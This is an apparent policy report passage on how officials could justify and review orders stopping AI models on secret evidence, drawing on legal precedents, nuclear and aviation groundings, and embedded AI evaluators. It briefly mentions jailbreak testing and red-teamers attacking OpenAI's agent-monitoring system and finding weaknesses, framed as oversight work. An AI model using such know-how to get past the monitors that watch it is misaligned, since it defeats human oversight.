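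Using different AI models to judge the evidence would help less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to get the same questions wrong. Kohli estimated how many independent judges they were worth:

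effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. On one set of questions c was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

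*SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, had a similar result with 21 AI judges, which were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors were more closely correlated within a model family than across families. Neither study was about dangerous AI, so the exact figures may not apply here. But testers who use the same benchmarks and AI tools could easily share blind spots.

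Nuclear early warning gets a better second opinion by using two different kinds of sensor. The United States watches for an attack with satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and with radar, which tracks missiles in flight. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Anthony Barrett's paper for the think tank RAND, explains that this screens out errors that affect only one of the two. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as a missile launch, which radar would not have confirmed.

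But the two systems can't protect against a fault outside both of them. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American command posts to display an attack. The number of missiles on the screens went from two to zero to 200, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Officers checked the raw sensor data and found that nobody had launched anything. The United States still requires two different sources to confirm an attack, as Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes.

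Two laboratories that try the same jailbreak prompt on an AI model could both make the same mistake, as two satellites could. A laboratory test and a record of criminals using the model are stronger evidence together, like a satellite and a radar, because the same mistake is unlikely to produce both. Like the officers in 1980, officials can also look at the original evidence, in this case the prompts and outputs, before acting on someone's summary.

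### Developers under the same curse

Developers face the same problem when they decide whether to release a model. If ten developers could each build the same dangerous model, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, at least one would release it about 40% of the time, and the others' caution would not prevent it.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company wanted defenders to get ahead before less careful developers had equivalent models. It expected its restraint to give defenders only some time.

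The curse is also a reason to discount an operator's confidence in its own model. If several developers have held back similar models and one has released its version, that developer is probably the most optimistic of the group. It may have better safeguards than the others, but officials should ask to see them.

Fear of careless rivals can make matters worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that the developers most worried about a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race, provided they think their own safety work is better than their rivals'. Every developer could believe that about itself. The paper presents this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, although the problem here comes from distrust, whereas in Bostrom and colleagues' model it comes from random errors.

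An outsider with the power to stop models can correct the most optimistic developer's mistake. But if ten outsiders have that power, the most pessimistic one can stop a model that everyone else rightly considers safe. A mistaken halt is usually less harmful than a mistaken release because it is easier to undo. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when someone can undo the step.

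### Remedies when nobody can pool the evidence

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone should do so less readily, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They offer three ways to do this.

The most obvious approach is for everyone to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. The paper acknowledges that this can be slow, that the people involved may not know of one another, and that sharing may itself be dangerous. All of these problems can arise with secret evidence about an AI model. For example, two intelligence agencies may not know that they are both investigating it.

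An agency can still share part of what it knows with another agency, such as how confident it is, roughly what kind of source it has, and whether both are relying on the same source. Whether they share a source is especially useful to know, because it can make the difference between a 27% and a 5.7% chance of danger. But people may still disagree after sharing everything, as the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak suggests.

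The next remedy needs no communication. Before acting, each person assumes that everyone else disagrees and asks how likely they are to be right in that case. In one of the paper's examples, two people who can each act alone should do so only if they estimate the net benefit to be at least about half the size of a typical error in their estimates. With four people, the estimated benefit should be at least the size of a full typical error.

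In the ten-observer example, suppose one observer is alarmed and knows that the other nine have examined the model and were not. From her own evidence alone, she would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 5.7% and stop it. But each colleague's lack of alarm is some evidence that the model is safe. Together, the nine lower the probability to about 0.4%, which is less than it was before anyone looked. If two of the ten are alarmed, the probability is about 3.1%, just enough to justify a stop.

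This calculation assumes that the others have looked at the same evidence. An agency that has intercepted a hacker's messages may be the only body that has seen them. Everyone else's silence is then very weak evidence, and the agency has no reason to lower its estimate because of it. But any official with a secret file can make this argument, so it helps to check whether other people with access to the same file, such as analysts at a second agency, found it as alarming.

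Discounting one's own alarm also creates a logical problem, which *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out. If everyone does it, silence stops being informative, because people might be staying silent despite being worried. Each of them could then reasonably go back to trusting their own judgement, and the same problem arises again. The post's mathematical solution is for people to randomise whether they act. In one case with 15 people, each of whom is right 75% of the time, someone who favours acting should do so only about 15% of the time, but no official could defend ignoring most alarms at random. The post finds that people do much better if they can vote, though one reader points out that the analysis fails if their errors are not independent.

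The last remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an institution, a vote or an agreed person. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would cancel the curse, because only one person's errors would then matter, although that person might still be a poor judge.

Leaving the decision to one trusted institution suits secret evidence fairly well, because no one else has to see the evidence. A law could let ten agencies report dangers but allow only one to order a stop, and require that agency to get a second opinion. The June order lacked this protection, because no other department had to approve it.

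Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often manage the curse without anyone thinking about it. A chemist can move a promising drug forward despite possible side effects, because many later tests exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI involves all three. He also advises large technology companies not to rely on their own first judgement, because governments may struggle to withdraw a popular product.

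Voting works badly when only one voter has seen the evidence, because the others must either trust that voter or vote without knowing the facts. It also works badly for dangers that most people miss. If each of ten observers has a 30% chance of noticing a danger, a majority of them will notice it less than 5% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone who can't hold a vote could imagine one and act only if they think it would pass. An official could imagine showing the file to a group of colleagues, but would have to guess how they would read it, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their views.

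None of this helps much between countries. If each government follows its own laws, the most optimistic one can still allow a release, and the most alarmed one can still sabotage it and risk retaliation. Voluntary agreement is still possible. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the pause until a conference in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines for continuing. Those scientists could talk openly about the risk, which rival governments with secret evidence cannot easily do.

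The strongest objection to the principle of conformity is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the cases where acting alone turned out well and forget the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. Unlike an official who stops a model on undisclosed evidence, Ellsberg also made his evidence public, so everyone could judge whether he had been right. The official may be just as right, but the operator and the public have no way to tell.

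## Whether undisclosed evidence can be fairly tested

Suppose an agency orders a company to switch off its model because a criminal group is using it to probe the control systems of gas pipelines. The agency won't say who the group is or how it found out. If the company could read the file, it might see that the agency had confused two models with similar names. It might recognise the supposed criminals as security testers working for a pipeline company. Or it might find that the report was accurate, but that closing one account would end the attacks without taking the model away from anyone else. A judge who read the file without the company's help would probably miss all of this, because the facts needed to notice it are in the company's records.

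Courts have struggled with secret evidence for decades, mostly in cases about terrorism, immigration and foreign investment. AI evidence has one advantage over most of the evidence in those cases: anyone who has the model and the right prompt can try a jailbreak again, which isn't possible with an informant's conversation.

### Handing over the unclassified evidence

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon. The sites were in or near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted the project, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Neither CFIUS nor the president showed Ralls the evidence behind these decisions.

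The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (Justia, 2014) that the President had deprived Ralls of its property without due process. The court required at least notice of the action, access to the evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014). Ralls had met with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and given it information, but it "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns.

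Anthropic may have been in a similar position in June. It says it argued with officials about the jailbreak without hearing about the suspected China-linked group.

The ruling gave Ralls only limited help. The government produced unclassified documents, as vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* describes, but the two sides settled in 2015, so no judge decided whether those documents justified the order. The court also let the government keep its classified evidence secret, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Ralls had a stronger claim than most foreign buyers because it already owned the wind farms, while foreign buyers usually notify CFIUS before they complete a purchase. An AI developer also owns its model, but the government could argue that an export control lets the developer keep the model and restricts only who may use it.

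Amazon's report came from a private company and probably wasn't classified, so a ruling like this one might have obliged the Commerce Department to hand it over. Anything from an intelligence agency would have stayed secret. Officials decide what to classify, so a right to see only unclassified evidence gives them a reason to classify more.

### A summary specific enough to answer

European judges have gone further. In 2001 the United Nations listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him what the evidence was. It gave officials three months to correct their procedure. They sent him a short summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze. In 2013 the court ruled for him again.

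Under the 2013 judgment, officials must give a person reasons specific enough to answer, and must be able to support at least one of them with evidence. If the officials won't show the judges the evidence, the judges ignore it. If they show it to the judges but not to the person, the judges can look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary. The judges then consider how much less weight, if any, the evidence deserves because the person could not comment on it.

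One allegation was that Kadi's companies in Albania had passed money to extremists. The court found this too vague because it did not identify the companies or the extremists and included no dates. Other allegations were specific enough for him to answer, but officials had produced nothing to support them.

An AI company could use the same distinction, because it can investigate a claim that its model helped someone attack water companies in May but not a claim that its model threatens national security. The standard would also matter directly if the European Commission ever had a model withdrawn, since the same court would make the final ruling.

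However, Kadi won only after the UN had removed him from its list in October 2012, when his assets had been frozen for about 11 years. A company that waited even one year for a ruling on its best model would probably have replaced the model by then.

### Lawyers who may read the secret file

Britain uses closed proceedings, in which a judge sees evidence that one party may not see. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) explains that the court can appoint a *special advocate* to make this less unfair. Special advocates are barristers with security clearance who read the secret evidence and represent the interests of the person who can't. They argue for the government to disclose more of it and challenge the rest in closed hearings. Sometimes they and the government's lawyers agree on further disclosure without a judge's ruling.

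The main weakness is that special advocates can't discuss the secret evidence with the person they are helping. If the secret evidence is a report that a man met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 March, his advocate can't ask him where he was that day. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects living under severe restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions, but British courts do not apply that rule to every kind of case.

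The UK government says closed proceedings properly balance open justice against national security and let judges consider sensitive evidence when someone sues the state, but the special advocates are less satisfied. In *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021), one of them describes a joint submission by 33 special advocates who had together worked on every case under the 2013 law that extended closed proceedings to ordinary civil claims. The Society of Conservative Lawyers quotes their criticism of the government's repeated assurances that it resourced the system properly and ran it as fairly as possible.

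Parliament had required a review of the law after five years, but the government took nearly three more years to appoint a reviewer. He reported in November 2022. The government had still not responded by April 2024, when 25 special advocates told the attorney general that they would accept no new appointments until it dealt with the defects, the Law Gazette reports. They made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The government published its response in May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved.

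A special advocate in an AI case would also need an engineer with clearance, because few barristers can tell an attack from a software update by reading network logs. The operator could explain its systems to both of them before they read the secret file, while they are still free to ask the operator questions.

### Deciding without the secret evidence

American judges took a different approach when TikTok challenged a 2024 law requiring its Chinese parent company to sell it or lose access to the US market. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. TikTok asked the court to exclude this evidence or appoint a special master, an independent person who could reduce the unfairness of using it. The court refused to appoint one but decided the case solely on the public filings, according to Lawfare.

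The government won anyway in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). TikTok (2024) complained in a later motion that the government had relied heavily on secret submissions while admitting it had no evidence that China had ever manipulated what Americans saw on the app or misappropriated their data. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law and said that it, too, had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had done so, because secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

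Setting undisclosed evidence aside is fair to the company, which then loses only on evidence it has had a chance to answer. This worked for the government in the TikTok case because the public evidence was enough. TikTok's ownership and the amount of data it collected were public knowledge, and Congress had acted on a risk rather than a particular incident. But if a stop order were based on one intercepted message, a judge who set the message aside might have to allow a dangerous model back online, and a judge who relied on it would be deciding against a company that had never seen it.

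### Export orders that judges can barely review

A company that receives an export order like the one in June may struggle to get a court to look at the evidence at all. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that law.

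Despite the exemption, a company can still argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, for example because using a model over the internet is not an export. Ralls faced a similar barrier, since Congress had shielded the President's decisions on foreign investment from review. According to vLex, the appeals court still heard Ralls's constitutional complaint about the process.

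Neither argument would normally let a judge ask whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious enough to justify taking two models offline. Even if a company won the right to see some of the evidence and answered it convincingly, the department that issued the order could still be the only one able to decide whether the answer was good enough.

### Running the test again

An independent evaluator can often check an AI finding faster than a court can. The intervener hands over the exact prompts, the settings and its rule for what counted as a success. The operator provides the same version of the model with the safeguards it had at the time, because a later update may have changed the result. The evaluator then runs the test on that model and on weaker ones, ideally without knowing which model gave which answers.

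Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator has to try a jailbreak many times. If it works on 3% of attempts, the chance that it never works in *n* attempts is 0.97ⁿ. An evaluator who stopped after 20 attempts would have a 54% chance of seeing only failures, and might wrongly clear the model. After 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. The intervener should therefore say how often the jailbreak failed as well as how often it worked.

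Evaluators can check an operator's claims in the same way. METR's *Updates* (2026), a list of publications by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes how a METR staff member and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An operator that answers an accusation by saying its monitoring is excellent should expect someone to test that monitoring.

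Rerunning a test is much less useful when people disagree about what the result means, as they did over Amazon's jailbreak. Another hundred attempts would not have settled how strong Fable 5's safeguards needed to be.

### Showing the file to a few people

An agency can brief the operator's security-cleared staff. They know the system and, unlike a special advocate, can search the company's records after reading the secret file. But they may have to ask colleagues for logs without explaining why, and their employer would like the accusation to be wrong. A small start-up may have no cleared staff, and a foreign operator almost certainly won't have any with American clearance.

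Another option is controlled viewing, in which people read a report in a secure room and leave without a copy. Evaluators already limit who sees confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

Each additional reader of the evidence gives hackers another target. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, when attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An intelligence agency would still want to examine an evaluator's security closely before showing it a file that could identify an informant.

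The agency can also *disclose the finding without the method or source*. It might say, "Your model writes working attacks on this brand of water pump in more than half of our attempts." The operator can then look for the weakness and change its safeguards, and the agency can rerun its secret test and report whether the fix worked. The operator may lose days by fixing the wrong thing a few times. It also has to trust that the agency is reporting the results honestly, though an evaluator who watched the agency run the test could vouch for that.

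### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators read secret material and report their conclusions to the public, much as a referee in a dispute over a stop would have to. However, the material they read belongs to the operator, while an operator facing a stop needs someone to check the government's secret evidence.

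In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. The six METR staff use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

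In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data without taking payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, say that there were redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

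When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the missing evidence, Anthropic refused to provide it. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the information could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Readers therefore have to take METR's word for a lot, but they have some reason to trust it. METR also read the private version of an Anthropic risk report and published a finding that the company can't have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

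After reading an unredacted Anthropic report in 2025, METR judged the redactions in the public version to be justified on balance (METR, 2025). In a dispute over a stop, a cleared evaluator could similarly compare a government's file with the summary the operator received and say whether the summary left out anything that would change the operator's answer.

OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR and three other organisations, two of which have published detailed terms:

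| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
| **Subject** | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| **What OpenAI can keep out of the report** | Non-public information; all results on models used only inside the company | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
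| **What the evaluator can still reveal** | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |

The Transluce terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the Apollo terms from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

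OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the evaluators' access falls short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

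Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which would be a serious problem in a dispute over a stop. A government that wants to block a release is worried about a model that nobody outside the company has used. An evaluator might know whether the accusation was true but be unable to say so in public. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get Transluce's complete findings, but the committee is part of OpenAI. A law on stopping models could fix this by letting evaluators answer a judge's or regulator's questions even if their contracts forbid it.

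Some evaluators also have business ties that would make them poor referees. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like a contractor's than an inspector's. Goodfire may do that work well, but a government would have good reason to want someone else to judge whether OpenAI's model was safe.

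### A report that someone has stolen the weights

Suppose an intelligence agency is secretly reading a foreign hacking group's messages. At 8 am it intercepts one in which a hacker boasts of copying the weights of an American company's best model. The message mentions a contractor's account and a date, and includes a small piece of a file. If the group learns the agency has the message, it will change how it communicates. The table shows what the agency could still disclose within a day.

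| Time | Who learns what | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| **10 am** | Two cleared members of the company's security team learn that someone may have copied the weights through a contractor's account in the past six weeks | Logins and outgoing traffic |
| **Noon** | The company's cloud supplier learns only that it must preserve its network logs | Whether its logs match the company's |
| **3 pm** | A cleared evaluator reads the message and the logs | Whether the logs fit the exact date |
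| **6 pm** | The agency receives digital fingerprints of the company's files | Whether the piece of file is genuine |
| **8 am next day** | The company's executives learn the conclusion and the general reasons | Whether a smaller fix would work |

Asking about six weeks hides the date in the message but requires more searching. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need about four and a half hours, and the transfer should stand out in the logs. Spread over the whole six weeks, the copying would need only about half a megabyte a second, which might not stand out. The security team might also find an innocent explanation, such as a contractor moving the model to a new data centre.

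The fingerprints let the two sides compare files without showing them to each other. A program turns a block of data into a short code that changes completely if even one bit changes. The company sends the agency a code for each block of its weights, and the agency calculates the codes for the piece it intercepted. If they match, the hackers almost certainly have at least part of the model. If they don't, the hackers may have made the piece up, converted the weights to another format, or cut the file in a different place.

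Rerunning the model can't show whether someone has copied it, because copying doesn't change its answers. Nobody can find out by experiment whether the hacker was exaggerating, whether a rival group planted the message, or who else has a copy. Clean logs are also weak evidence if the thief was an insider who could edit them.

The company could also point out that taking the model offline would achieve little, since the thieves would still have their copy. If the copying was still under way, the company could cut off the contractor's account and block large outgoing transfers while customers kept using the model.

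### What remains a matter of trust

Jailbreaks and test results are the easiest undisclosed evidence to check, whether they come from a rival, a government laboratory or a confidential report, because an evaluator can repeat them without showing the operator the method. A government that relies on such evidence and refuses to let anyone outside the government repeat it should have to explain why, and classification is a poor reason when cleared evaluators are available. Forecasts are harder to check because an evaluator can test a half-trained model as it is today, but not what it will be able to do in three months.

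An operator can partly test reports about how people are using its model, because it has logs. Officials have to disclose enough for the operator to search them, such as a rough date and the kind of task. Whistleblowers' claims can also be partly tested. An evaluator inside the company can ask for all the results of a particular test without saying that an employee reported one of them missing. If managers have deleted the result, the evaluator may find only a gap, and will then have to decide whom to believe.

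Claims about who someone really is, what they intend, or whether an informant is honest remain mostly a matter of trust. A judge or special advocate can ask whether the informant has been right before and whether the agency has a second source, but can't reproduce what the informant observed. Even if officials had named the organisation they suspected in June, Anthropic could not have determined from its logs whether that organisation was secretly working with China.

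## When a stop may come before a hearing, and how it should end

Even a quick check of secret evidence takes hours, and a court case can take years. If the danger is real, people may be hurt in the meantime. Regulators in other industries have long been able to stop something first and give its owner a hearing later, and American courts have set rough limits on that power.

In 1906 Chicago's health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold-storage warehouse had rotted, and demanded them for destruction. The warehouse company wanted a hearing first, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), partly because it could sue for damages afterwards if the poultry turned out to be sound. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials had suspended a racehorse trainer after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that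 the test justified suspending him before a hearing, but ruled for him because state law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards.

A stop can come before a hearing if there is decent evidence and the hearing follows soon. How good the evidence must be and how soon the hearing must follow depend on the danger.

### Why regulators grounded the 737 MAX on different days

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, after Australia, Singapore and several others had acted, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019).

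These regulators knew little more than that two new planes of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. Britain's safety notice, UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing 737-8 "MAX" and Boeing 737-9 "MAX" Limitation of Operations* (2019), refers to "external reports" of similarities between the crashes. The EU's regulator, EASA (2019), explained that at such an early stage it "cannot be excluded" that the crashes had similar causes.

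Canada waited a day longer. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, had said on 11 March that he would board a MAX "without hesitation", National Observer reports. On the morning of 13 March his officials received satellite tracking data for the Ethiopian flight. In remarks carried by Wings Magazine, Garneau said the data suggested a "possible, although unproven" similarity to the Indonesian crash. He closed Canadian airspace to the plane that day.

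The United States followed hours later. According to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had maintained until then that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe. The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new evidence from wreckage, which showed how the plane was configured just after take-off, and from "newly refined" satellite data.

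The FAA had received tracking data two days earlier. PaxEx.Aero (2019) concludes that the American and Canadian regulators made different decisions partly on the same data. That conclusion may be a little unfair if the data needed refining before anyone could interpret it. But the Europeans had already grounded the plane because they couldn't rule out a shared cause, while the FAA wanted some positive sign of one.

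After the first crash, FAA engineers had also estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the public didn't learn of the estimate until a congressional committee released it in December 2019. The FAA therefore had some of the best evidence but was one of the last regulators to act. It had also certified the plane, so grounding it meant casting doubt on its own work.

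The early regulators were right, because the same flight-control software had contributed to both crashes. Their decision was also easier than many decisions to stop an AI system would be. Passengers could usually take another plane, and Boeing itself eventually recommended the suspension, though it still expressed confidence in the aircraft, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*.

### What the order allowed, and how it ended

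The FAA's order took effect immediately, but planes already in the air could finish their flights. Airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair, and Boeing could get certificates to test design changes. The first Fable 5 letter, by contrast, barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model they needed to fix.

Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, signed the order and gave his reasons. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The order had no end date and would last until the FAA decided that the emergency was over.

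That took 20 months. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the conditions for flying again, which included four design changes, a sensor test on each plane and a trial flight. One of the changes was to reroute some wires to meet a safety standard, although the wires had not caused either crash. Fixing them was sensible, but it shows how the conditions for ending a stop can grow once a regulator is examining the product.

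### A nuclear plant whose operators were asleep

In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that control-room operators at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty. It investigated for about a week, then ordered the owner to shut down the one reactor that was running and keep both off. The order took effect at once, although nothing had gone wrong with either reactor.

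The NRC can issue such an order if it finds that public health or safety requires it. Under its current rules, a plant's owner can ask for a full hearing and for a quicker ruling on whether the order should have taken effect immediately. The owner wins the quicker ruling if the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

This division would suit AI well. A judge might need months to decide whether a model is dangerous, but could decide within days whether officials had enough evidence to act without a hearing.

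The Peach Bottom order had no fixed end either. The owner had to produce a plan that satisfied the NRC, and the first reactor restarted in April 1989, two years later. Customers still had electricity, because the company could get it elsewhere. The NRC also had time for a week of checking, since sleepy operators make an accident more likely without making one imminent.

### Taking down criminal networks with a judge's permission

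A private company that wants to stop someone else's computers needs a court order. Since 2010 Microsoft has obtained many such orders against *botnets*, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Microsoft typically files its case under seal. The judge orders the companies that manage the criminals' internet addresses to redirect those addresses to Microsoft, and the defendants find out afterwards.

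Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the main US rule on such orders, an applicant whose opponent is absent must swear to specific facts showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard. Its lawyer must also explain why the other side should not be given notice. Microsoft's usual explanation is that warned criminals would move to new servers. Professional rules also require the lawyer to tell the judge about facts that hurt the case.

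The order normally expires after 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for the same period. The target can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. The applicant posts a bond to cover losses if the order proves wrong. Microsoft's bonds have ranged from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

These safeguards did not prevent a serious mistake in 2014. Criminals were using No-IP, a legitimate service that gives people stable addresses for their home computers. A judge in Nevada let Microsoft take over more than 20 of No-IP's domains without hearing from No-IP. Microsoft meant to block the criminals and let everyone else's traffic through, but its systems failed, and about 4 million addresses stopped working, by No-IP's count.

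No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it. They settled within days, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals and had acted immediately once it saw the evidence. Microsoft might have achieved the same result without the outage by calling No-IP first.

Acting without warning makes sense against a criminal gang, but Microsoft did it to No-IP, an innocent company whose customers were misbehaving. Most AI developers are more like No-IP than like a gang. They can't disappear overnight, and they usually want to know if someone is using their model to hack into power stations.

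Botnet cases are also a poor test of whether judges can catch weak evidence, because the criminals rarely appear in court to dispute it. An AI developer would bring lawyers and engineers, who would be worth hearing before the stop if at all possible.

### Florida's attempt to restrict OpenAI's development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continued. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that he wants OpenAI barred from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants minors kept off ChatGPT and its human-like manner limited.

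Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion describes several incidents OpenAI disclosed, including the attack on Hugging Face, and cites Axios reporting on tens of thousands of others under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about some of the incidents in the motion when they happened. But by September, OpenAI knew far more about them than Florida did.

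Uthmeier argues in his motion that OpenAI has practically asked for the order. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he writes, referring to Altman's public calls for AI development to slow down. OpenAI had also announced it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards and "alignment improvements". A voluntary pause shows that stopping is possible, but it makes a court order look less urgent. OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

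Progress has been slow. OpenAI moved the original lawsuit to federal court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September the judge sent it back to state court because the federal court had no jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The two sides had spent much of the summer establishing which court should hear the case. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as "under deliberation" and records no ruling on it.

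Uthmeier has to show that he is likely to win the underlying case, which is about deceiving and endangering ChatGPT's users. A judge may not see why that case justifies controlling models OpenAI hasn't released. Uthmeier failed to show he was likely to win in August 2025, when he asked a federal court for an injunction against Snapchat. The judge thought the state law Uthmeier was enforcing was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025).

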